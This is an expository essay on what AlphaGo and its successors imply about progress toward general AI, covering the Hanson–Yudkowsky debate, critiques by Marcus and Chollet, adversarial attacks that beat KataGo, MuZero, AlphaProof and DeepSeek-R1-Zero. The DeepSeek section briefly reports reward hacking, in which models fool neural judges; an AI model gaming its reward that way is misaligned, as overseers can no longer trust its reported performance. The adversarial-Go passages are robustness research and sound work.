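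Hanson connected the two questions in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), where he said AGI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. He argued that the chance of an early surprise depends on how "lumpy" progress is, or how much of it comes in a few large steps. If AGI needs a single discovery with an average wait of 200 years, the chance is one in 200 every year. If it needs many small discoveries, their random delays average out and an early arrival is very unlikely. The table keeps the average total wait at 200 years and assumes that the steps come one after another, each after a random delay.

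| Steps needed | Average wait per step | Chance of AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 9.5% |
| 2 | 100 years | 1.8% |
| 4 | 50 years | 0.08% |

If AlphaGo persuaded someone that AI advances in larger steps than they had thought, it could reasonably raise their probability of AGI within 20 years without changing their average estimate of when AGI will arrive. Hanson told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was "a lump" and didn't fit a picture in which all teams make equal progress at all times. But he thought computing had seen similar lumps for 70 years.

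Hanson's best measure of lumpiness was academic citations. Their distribution is about equally uneven in every field, including mathematics, and the few most-cited papers receive a relatively small share of the total. This is indirect evidence at best, because a paper's citation count doesn't measure how much the paper improved any system's performance.

Hanson trusted people with long and broad experience of AI to judge how close AGI was. He thought they could look at AlphaGo and list the simplifying assumptions that had made the problem easier, whereas people with less experience were tempted to think that a machine at human level in one area could reach it in all of them. He said researchers in the 1960s had made that mistake about chess. He told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would especially influence his view of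 intelligence, and that more examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could also change it. AlphaGo's value network looks like such an innovation, so his scepticism about Go depends mostly on how narrow the game is.

### What they said later

In a 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise, and by how fast such systems improve with more computation. He could now imagine people scaling a system to human level or beyond without any self-improvement. That made it more plausible to him that AI would stay below superintelligence for a while before a foom began, though he wasn't sure this would help.

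This changes his position on both questions. If AGI needs less design work than he had thought, it could arrive sooner, but going from human-level AI to superintelligence could also take longer than he argued in 2008.

After OpenAI released GPT-3, Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's essay and thought that much of it also applied to GPT-3 and its predecessor, GPT-2. These models used a simple, standard design with a lot of computation, and beat more specialised programs at some tasks. A year later he estimated that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else, which is a real lead but well short of one project outgrowing the rest of the world.

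*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate, compares both men's predictions by asking whose readers would have been more surprised by later events. It favors Yudkowsky on Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson had considered promising. It favors Hanson on sharing, because most AI researchers now use the same kind of network and an improvement in one project often helps others. It also favors Hanson on computation, where Yudkowsky had estimated in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. The review rates Hanson slightly higher overall.

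*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky on whether AI needs human knowledge, and the training of GPT-4 on a large share of everything people have written as evidence for Hanson. Which evidence matters more depends on which program is more like a future AGI. But language models also count against the defence that Yudkowsky challenged Hanson's side to write down in 2017. They needed human knowledge, as Hanson expected, but they absorbed a great deal of it in a single training run, without companies having to supply it in separate components.

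The review also casts doubt on Yudkowsky's memory of the debate. He later said he had argued to Hanson that humans can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", but a search of the book for the relevant words did not turn up that argument.

Hanson's own timeline seems to have changed little. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary of his views, in which he wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition within the next few centuries. It would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He thought doubling times had been relatively steady so far because single innovations are usually tiny compared with the world economy.

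Astral Codex Ten considers Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008, because he expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains and machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading. But his argument that broad abilities need a lot of accumulated detail does not depend on uploading, and neither does Christiano's later case for gradual progress.

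## Do board games say anything about general intelligence?

Hanson thought AlphaGo Zero was weak evidence about AGI because board games are narrow. Other critics pointed out that Go is unusually convenient for a computer, that DeepMind built useful structure into its programs, and that the programs practised far more than any person. They added that developers with enough data can make programs skilled at many known tasks. Since 2022, researchers have also shown that superhuman Go programs lose to strategies that human amateurs can beat.

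People who take the Go results seriously give all of these critics the same reply, that the results were evidence about learning methods. Yudkowsky never claimed that AlphaGo was a general system. Brundage, who distinguished general methods from general systems before the Seoul match, thought the methods were fairly general because researchers had already applied deep reinforcement learning to robotics and dialogue. AlphaGo's inability to do anything except play Go therefore doesn't count against this argument. A critic has to show that the method succeeded because of something special about board games, or that the network learned less about Go than its results suggest.

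### A convenient problem

In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI* (2016), the Microsoft researcher John Langford criticised a claim on Slashdot that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs. Go programmers had known for a decade that Monte Carlo tree search works unusually well in Go, so he was unsure whether AlphaGo's algorithm would carry over to board games where that kind of search works less well. AlphaZero largely resolved that doubt in 2017 by learning chess and shogi.

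Langford was also concerned about exploration, which means trying new actions to learn what happens. DeepMind's Atari program mostly chose the action that looked best and occasionally tried a random one. He suspected this was why its results were unimpressive on about a quarter of the games.

Suppose a game gives a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and a wrong choice sends the player back to the start. A player who chooses at random succeeds about once in a million (2^20) attempts. A player who remembers every mistake needs at most 21. Langford wrote that researchers had efficient exploration strategies for programs that store what they learn in a table, but no practical equivalent for programs that must generalise from one situation to another, as neural networks do.

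Go mostly avoids this difficulty. Every game has a winner, and in self-play the opponent is always about equally strong, so even a program that moves at random wins about half its games and can learn from the results. AlphaGo's success is therefore weak evidence about problems where a beginner almost never succeeds.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) accepted that AlphaZero's mechanisms may be enough for games that share Go's convenient features, which are two players, no hidden information, no chance and a zero-sum outcome. He doubted that they would be enough for some other games. Civilization involves planning under uncertainty, Diplomacy requires players to form coalitions, and charades requires acting and an understanding of what other people are thinking.

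AlphaGo Zero's training depended on several features of Go at once, and many practical problems lack at least one of them.

| Feature of Go | How AlphaGo Zero used it | A problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, which DeepMind supplied | The search worked out the exact position after any series of moves | Predicting how customers will react to a new product |
| No hidden information | The network received almost everything that affects the result | Poker |
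| A clear winner | Training pushed the value estimate towards the result | Judging an essay |
| Fast, cheap simulation | The program played 4.9 million games in three days | Testing a drug on patients |

This objection limits where the method works without changes, but it doesn't refute the finding that a network can learn expert judgement where these conditions hold. Earlier programmers had failed to give Go programs that judgement. The implications for timelines depend on how much valuable work meets the conditions or could be made to meet them. Mathematics and programming meet some of them, since a computer can check a formal proof or run a program. DeepMind later relaxed the first condition with MuZero, a program that plans with a model it has learned.

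### What DeepMind built in

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. Marcus thought this was wrong. He wrote that what any mind or program can do is a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing information, k for built-in knowledge, and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be very small. Marcus found that DeepMind had built in the following:

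- Monte Carlo tree search;
- convolutional layers, which look for the same patterns everywhere on the board;
- a procedure for using rotated and reflected positions;
- the structure of the board and the rules of the game.

The programmers also knew the subject well. Seventeen people wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper. Fan Hui was one of them, and ten had worked on the first AlphaGo paper.

Marcus thought DeepMind's Atari program was closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo, because it had no built-in rules, no tree search and no representation designed for a particular game. He suspected, without direct evidence, that DeepMind had tried it on Go and not reported that it failed. He argued that if it couldn't learn Go, AlphaGo's success was partly due to its additional structure.

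Later experiments show that some items on Marcus's list mattered more than others. AlphaZero did not use the board's rotations and reflections, and it still won about 60% of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Search mattered much more, because it added over 2,100 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's play and supplied the move probabilities that the network learned to imitate.

Convolution falls between these two. Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), an analysis of the paper, counted Go's fit with convolutional networks among the special features that made the method workable. Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if a version without convolution or something similar worked as well after comparable training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues came close to testing this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), where they trained a Go program with a vision transformer,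 a network design that assumes less about how patterns repeat across an image. It beat professionals in two games out of three and, by their estimate, reached the level of the best humans when it searched heavily. But, roughly as Marcus expected, it learned more slowly than a convolutional network and played worse with the same amount of search.

Marcus is right that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate. But DeepMind built in only a few things, and it used tree search and convolution for Go, chess and shogi. The implications for timelines depend on how much more would have to be built in for AGI. Marcus expected different kinds of task to need different machinery, such as tree search for board games, operations on grammatical trees for language, and an understanding of other minds for social problems. In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, he proposed ten candidates,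 including representations of objects and causality. LeCun answered that none of them had to be built in.

This is close to Yudkowsky's question of whether intelligence depends on a few mechanisms or hundreds. If Marcus is right, researchers have many components left to design, and AGI is probably further away. He admitted this part of his case was weaker than his criticism of DeepMind, because nobody had systematically tested which built-in knowledge helps across many kinds of problem. Language models have since learned to write grammatical text without special machinery for grammatical trees, which counts against at least one item on his list.

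### How much practice the programs needed

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. One question asked when a program would be able to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. For comparison, respondents were told that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. By those estimates, AlphaGo had played 2,000 times as many games as Lee.

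The 42 researchers who answered gave a median estimate of 17.6 years, or about the start of 2034, for humanlike efficiency at Go, so they clearly did not think AlphaGo had achieved it. Respondents who were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of that within 45 years. The researchers therefore seem to have regarded humanlike efficiency at Go as much easier than AGI, although different groups answered the two questions.

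Carey estimates that AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to overtake the version that beat Lee, or 50 times Lee's lifetime total. The earlier version's ratio was about 2,000, but the improvement is only approximate because that figure relies on a guess that it played a hundred million games. The improvement still suggests that much of the original inefficiency came from DeepMind's early methods rather than a fixed limit of neural networks.

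Readers of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay pointed out that counting games leaves out the other ways people study Go. The count also leaves out most of AlphaGo Zero's calculation, since the program ran 1,600 simulations before every move.

A program that learns Go inefficiently just needs more computing power, since it can always play another game. Inefficient learning is a much greater problem where experience is slow or expensive to collect. Marcus gave the example of DeepMind's experiments with language, in which programs needed much more data than children to learn new words. The need for practice therefore matters mainly in combination with the first objection. Together, they make the Go result a poor guide to problems that a computer can't easily simulate, but they don't weaken it as evidence about other problems.

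### Skill that data can buy

*On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the software engineer François Chollet (2019), argued that no level of skill at a single task demonstrates intelligence. This objection would apply even to a program that learned Go from 50,000 games. People who play chess well are probably intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they had to use a general ability to learn it. A machine may reach the same level without such an ability, so its skill alone doesn't show that it is intelligent.

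Chollet described two ways for developers to "buy" skill. They can write their own knowledge into the program, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or train it on practically unlimited data. In an extreme case, a program could store a huge table of situations with the right action for each, and treat any new situation like the most similar one in the table. With enough data it could play any video game well, but it would have almost no ability to handle unfamiliar situations.

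François Chollet's main example of skill gained through huge amounts of training data was OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. The system could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A fair test must account for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from old ones. He called the ability to handle new examples of a familiar task "local" generalisation. "Broad" generalisation is the ability to handle a whole category of tasks, such as making coffee in any kitchen, without further human help. He thought deep learning had achieved only the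 local kind.

AlphaGo Zero can't have worked like Chollet's table. It played 29 million games in its longest run, which at 150 moves each is about 4.4 billion positions, while Go has roughly 10^172. After the opening, most positions in a new game are new to it, so the network must have learned something that applies to them. Chollet could accept this and still call it local generalisation, because they are all positions in Go.

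A better reply to Chollet uses his own distinction between a process and its product. He thought the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to its engineers, who studied chess and wrote down what they learned. DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaZero the rules and a training procedure, and the procedure produced the skill. It worked for three games with almost no changes. By Chollet's standard, the procedure therefore has some generality, although it covers a narrow range of tasks and needs an enormous amount of experience.

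So Chollet's argument removes the reason to update on a program's skill alone, but not the reason to update on how the program acquired that skill. Yudkowsky had relied on the latter, so he could treat Deep Blue differently. Chollet's history of chess is still a reason for caution, because many people in the 1970s thought that a chess champion would need general abilities such as planning and learning, and Deep Blue won without most of them. The commenter in *[Link] AlphaGo* who said that Yudkowsky's argument "proves too much" had the same history in mind.

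### Learning unfamiliar games

Chollet's paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test made up of visual puzzles that need very little prior knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released a third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It replaces the static puzzles of the first two versions with small video games and, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), tests exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out the goal.

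*Schema* (2026), a paper on a system for exploring unfamiliar environments, describes the games as grids of 64 by 64 cells. The player has to discover the rules and the objective by trying things, and later levels combine the rules in harder ways. The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private for its own evaluations and competitions, so that developers could not train on them. AlphaZero could not start one of these games unless somebody first gave it the rules and the winning condition.

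The scoring rewards fast learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, compares the number of actions a program takes on a level with a human baseline from people playing for the first time. For a completed level,

level score = (human actions / program's actions)²

with a maximum of 115%. A program that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that doesn't finish the level scores nothing. The overall score averages the levels of each game, with more weight on later ones, and then averages the games.

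Scores rose quickly during 2026. The best AI model scored 0.50% at the release in March, while people could solve every game, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. On 24 July, the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name, from the AI company Anthropic, had scored 30.16%.

The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives two results for the same model, both dated 3 September. Each result used a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages the model's memory.

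| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score, 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with memory features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

If GPT-6 Astra finished every level, a score of 62.7% would mean it took about 26% more actions than the human baseline. The foundation treats the 62.7% score as the one to compare with other models. The 99.9% score is a real result for the model and OpenAI's software together, but the gap between the scores shows how much depends on that software. The foundation also said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

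Marcus criticized AlphaZero in 2018 because it could not quickly learn the rules of a new game, as people can. That is still true of AlphaZero, but these results show that some AI systems can now do it. In a 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play. The median answer was 12.4 years, or late 2028. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle whether AI has met that milestone early, because its games are simpler than many commercial ones and performance is measured in actions instead of minutes.

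A high score also doesn't fully meet Chollet's standard. The scoring counts a model's actions in a new game but not its earlier training, so a developer could raise the score by building thousands of similar games for practice, without making the model learn more efficiently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related concern that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical dialogue, questions Chollet's definition itself. It accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that.

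### Superhuman with bugs

The remaining objection is about Go itself. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol a second time, Yudkowsky compared looking for its mistakes to looking for profitable patterns in share prices by eye. If a professional thought one move was best and AlphaGo chose another, he wrote, people should conclude that the professional was wrong. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he instead called it "superhuman with bugs". He expected Go programs without such bugs within a few years and thought chess programs had already reached that stage.

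By 2022, the open-source Go program KataGo was far stronger than any human by ordinary measures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started from a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side of the games. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues began with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to stronger versions as the adversary improved.

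Researchers first trained an adversary that got KataGo to pass too early and lose on a technicality of the computer scoring rules. When they blocked this trick, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a second adversary against the protected program, and this one won without relying on the technicality. The second adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

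The table shows how often this second adversary beat KataGo without the protection against passing.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Running ten million simulations takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defense against the adversary. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

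Even so, the adversary is a bad Go player and loses to human amateurs. This exposes a limit of Elo ratings, which assume that if A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, so a rating based only on those games would put it about 620 points above KataGo. The ratings behind the trend in computer Go measure how well programs do against ordinary opponents, so they don't show how badly a program can lose to someone looking for its weaknesses.

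People can use the trick too. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

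KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used 4,096 simulations.

Tseng and colleagues later tested three defences:

- **More practice with known attacks.** KataGo's developers kept adding positions to its training as people discovered new attacks.
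- **Repeated attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds.
- **A different network.** They attacked their vision transformer to find out whether convolution was the cause.

New adversaries beat all three.

| Defence | Simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
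| Known attacks, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to the adversaries it had already faced. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations but only 4% when it used 4,096. Most of the successful new attacks were still versions of the ring trick. The differences between these versions look slight to a person, and novices can easily learn to defend against them, but KataGo had to learn each version almost separately.

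A defender of the Go results can call this test unfair because the adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, and nobody can practise against a fixed copy of a human professional. As far as Wang and colleagues know, people also used KataGo for about three years without finding the weakness. Despite the attacks, neural networks and search still took Go programs from amateur strength to far beyond the best humans in ordinary play.

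The failures count more heavily against Yudkowsky's argument that a network had acquired something like a master's intuition. A person who understands why a group of stones is in danger can apply that understanding to a ring of any shape. KataGo played tens of millions of games without learning to do this reliably. Its judgement is excellent in positions like those that arise in self-play but can be worse than an amateur's elsewhere, as Chollet's idea of local generalisation would predict. This makes the Go result weaker evidence that artificial networks learn the way the human cortex does.

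How much weaker depends on the cause, which is still uncertain. The vision transformer result suggests that convolution is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore strategies it never uses. That would be a version of the exploration problem Langford described, and training against more varied opponents might solve it. They also think the weakness may come from deep learning in general, in which case changing the training scheme would not be enough.

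## Did the methods that won at Go lead towards general AI?

After AlphaZero, DeepMind's researchers tested how far its methods would work beyond board games with known rules. They first removed the need to supply the rules, and later applied the same kind of search to mathematical proof. But the most general AI systems, large language models, came from a different line of work. They learn by predicting text that people have written, and AI companies later used reinforcement learning to improve them.

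### MuZero

AlphaZero's search relied on rules that DeepMind had supplied. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns its own substitute for the rules.

MuZero uses three learned functions:

- The representation function turns an observation, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
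- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network did.

The search is close to AlphaZero's, but it moves between hidden states instead of board positions. In training, MuZero takes a position from one of its own games and follows the next five actions through the dynamics function. At each step, training pushes the predicted reward towards the actual reward, the predicted value towards the later result, and the move probabilities towards those the search found. The hidden state only has to contain what MuZero needs to predict these three quantities, so it doesn't have to resemble a board.

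MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, while using a smaller network for each evaluation. In Go, planning with the learned model worked as well as planning with the real rules, even when MuZero had about 100 times as much search time as in training. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier program. MuZero beat that program in 42 of the games.

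Brundage wrote in 2016 that AlphaGo would have impressed him more if DeepMind's existing Atari algorithm had learned Go. MuZero nearly met that standard, since one algorithm learned both Atari games and Go with modest changes to its settings. But Schrittwieser and colleagues noted that methods without planning were still far behind at chess and Go. That gap supports Marcus's suspicion that the original Atari program could not have done what AlphaGo did.

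Search was less useful in Atari than in Go. MuZero's Atari scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and it played well with only one. Search was more useful during training than during play. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced search-based training with a standard method without search, the program learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and reached a much lower final score.

MuZero relaxed only one of the conditions that made Go convenient. It still needed a game it could play over and over, and it used 20 billion frames of experience per Atari game, or more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A more data-efficient version used 200 million frames per game, or 39 days. In MuZero's learned model, the same action in the same state always had the same result, and the method did not directly address games with hidden information.

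### AlphaProof

Formal mathematics has two of Go's advantages, exact rules and a clear result. Lean, a computer language for writing proofs, checks every step. It shows the facts established so far and the goals still to prove, and a person or program advances the proof with short commands called tactics.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described AlphaProof, which several of AlphaGo's developers, including Silver and Aja Huang, helped to build. AlphaProof kept AlphaZero's main loop. A network suggests tactics and estimates how far the proof is from completion, a tree search tries the suggestions, and the results train the network.

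DeepMind had to change how the search scores a position, because one tactic can split a goal into several parts that all need proof. In AlphaProof, each tactic subtracts one point, and a divided goal gets the score of the part that needs the most tactics. If one part needs three more tactics and the other seven, the score is -7 rather than the total of -10. This scoring favors dividing problems into parts of similar difficulty.

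DeepMind also added a great deal that AlphaZero had done without:

- **Human text.** The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematics.
- **Human proofs.** It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
- **A supply of problems.** Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but mathematics has no single starting position. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements. A faulty translation was still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove whatever it said.
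- **Practice on one problem.** For the hardest problems, DeepMind generated many variants and trained AlphaProof on them before it tried the original again.

In the 2016 LessWrong discussion of AlphaGo, one participant pointed out that theorem proving lacked Go's endless supply of examples. DeepMind largely overcame this with AlphaProof, but needed a language model to do so. AlphaProof therefore has more in common with the original AlphaGo, which imitated people before learning from its own play, than with AlphaGo Zero.

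AlphaProof solved more problems when DeepMind gave it more computation. The table shows results on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. The IMO set excludes geometry problems.

| Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% | 27.9% |
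| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. But each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, far longer than contestants have. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and a language model suggested candidate answers for problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof.

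AlphaProof was weak at combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems in 2024 and only 20.3% of the past ones, compared with 75.7% of past number theory problems. Hubert and colleagues point out that contest problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematicians invent new ones.

Other developers have since gone further, with and without tree search. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Harmonic's Aristotle system, which combines tree search with informal reasoning, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO. Two other systems, one of them AxiomProver, solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

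### The route through human text

Neither MuZero nor AlphaProof is a general system. Language models came much closer, even though their training was the opposite of AlphaGo Zero's, which used no human games. Developers trained them to predict the next token in as much human text as they could collect. A single model could then write poems, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, acknowledged this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay he wrote with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They wrote that agents trained in simulated games never became able to solve the open-ended problems of the real world. Human text offered a way around that difficulty, so researchers largely dropped learning from experience in favour of more general systems.

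Silver and Sutton thought that when the field turned to imitating people, its systems became less able to discover what people don't know. DeepMind had seen this in Go, where the self-taught network outplayed the one trained on human games. The obvious next step was to train a language model on human text and then let it improve through trial and error.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear example in January 2025, a language model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the work, describes how the company trained it. Before starting reinforcement learning, developers usually train a language model on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek skipped this step because its researchers suspected that human ways of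 reasoning would limit what the model tried.

At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A simple program then gave every answer a reward, comparing mathematical answers with the known solution and running code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and final answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because models tend to find ways of fooling such judges, a problem known as reward hacking.

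Training then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward - average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Ignoring the reward for format, suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, while the others earn nothing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has an advantage of -0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. Limits on the size of each change keep the model from shifting too far at once.

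If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. This is the exploration problem that Langford raised about AlphaGo. Training on human text largely solved it for DeepSeek. Before reinforcement learning, the model already got 15.6% of answers right on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. At that rate, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts is 1 - 0.844^16, or 93%. A model that succeeded once in a million attempts would almost never produce a correct answer to learn from.

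Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Its score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average contestant's. The score reached 86.7% when the model answered each question several times and gave its most common answer. The model also began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried alternatives. Part of the improvement in its score came suddenly at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer.

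R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained its public model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages that brought back human examples and preferences.

### How similar is this to AlphaZero?

AlphaZero and R1-Zero both generated their own attempts and learned from results that a simple rule could check. Neither was trained on worked solutions during reinforcement learning. The two systems differed in most other ways, and AlphaProof falls between them.

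| | AlphaZero | AlphaProof | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data before reinforcement learning | none | 300 billion tokens and 300,000 proof steps | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Source of tasks | games against itself | problems translated into Lean | questions with checkable answers |
| Source of reward | result of the game | Lean's check of the proof | correct answer and format |
| Tree search | yes | yes | no |
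| Value estimates | yes | yes | no |

Tree search is the most important difference. DeepSeek tried it early in the project and gave it up for two reasons, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises. First, there were too many possibilities. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, while R1-Zero's answers could run to 65,536 tokens, with a huge choice of tokens at every step. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. Second, DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough value model to guide the search, because it's hard to tell whether a half-finished argument will lead to the right answer.

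R1-Zero instead learned to try an approach, detect a mistake and start again within a single long answer. This serves some of the purposes of a search, but it provides much less information for training. AlphaZero's search gave the network better move probabilities to learn from at every position, whereas R1-Zero got one reward for a whole answer. If the answer was correct, training reinforced its good and bad steps alike. This is closer to how DeepMind refined the first AlphaGo's policy network, by making all of the winner's moves more probable.

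Tree search may still work for language models despite DeepSeek's failure with it. DeepSeek's researchers thought it could still help a trained model find answers. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes an attempt to bring it back by treating 256 tokens as one move, so that an answer of 16,384 tokens is at most 64 moves long, shorter than a typical chess game.

The other major difference is that DeepSeek's model started from human text. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the base model had learned from web pages and e-books containing a lot of mathematics and code, so it had already seen many examples of reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers thought this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then identify and strengthen. The training questions also came from people, although *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside analysis, describes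 their sources as unknown. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

A critic could therefore say that R1-Zero mostly learned to make more reliable use of what it had absorbed from people, whereas AlphaZero discovered its knowledge of chess on its own. The rise in R1-Zero's AIME score leaves open how much of its skill was new, but it shows that trial and error with a simple reward can greatly improve a broad system, which nobody had shown in Go.

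### "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton saw results like these as the start of a return to learning from experience. In an essay that Crouse reported on in April 2025 (*Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*), they divided recent AI into an era of simulation, which included AlphaGo, and an era of human data, which produced language models. They expected the next era to combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

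They argued that developers had nearly used up the human data that could still improve a strong model in mathematics, programming and science. Future agents would therefore have to produce their own data. In their view, such agents would:

- learn continuously over months or years instead of in short conversations;
- act on the world and observe it directly, not just exchange text with people;
- learn from measured consequences instead of human opinions of their answers;
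- plan and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought.

Silver and Sutton suggested setting the goals through a reward that combines real-world measurements and changes in response to the user. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the system would adjust it if the user was dissatisfied. An agent could plan by learning a model that predicts the effects of its actions, much as MuZero did.

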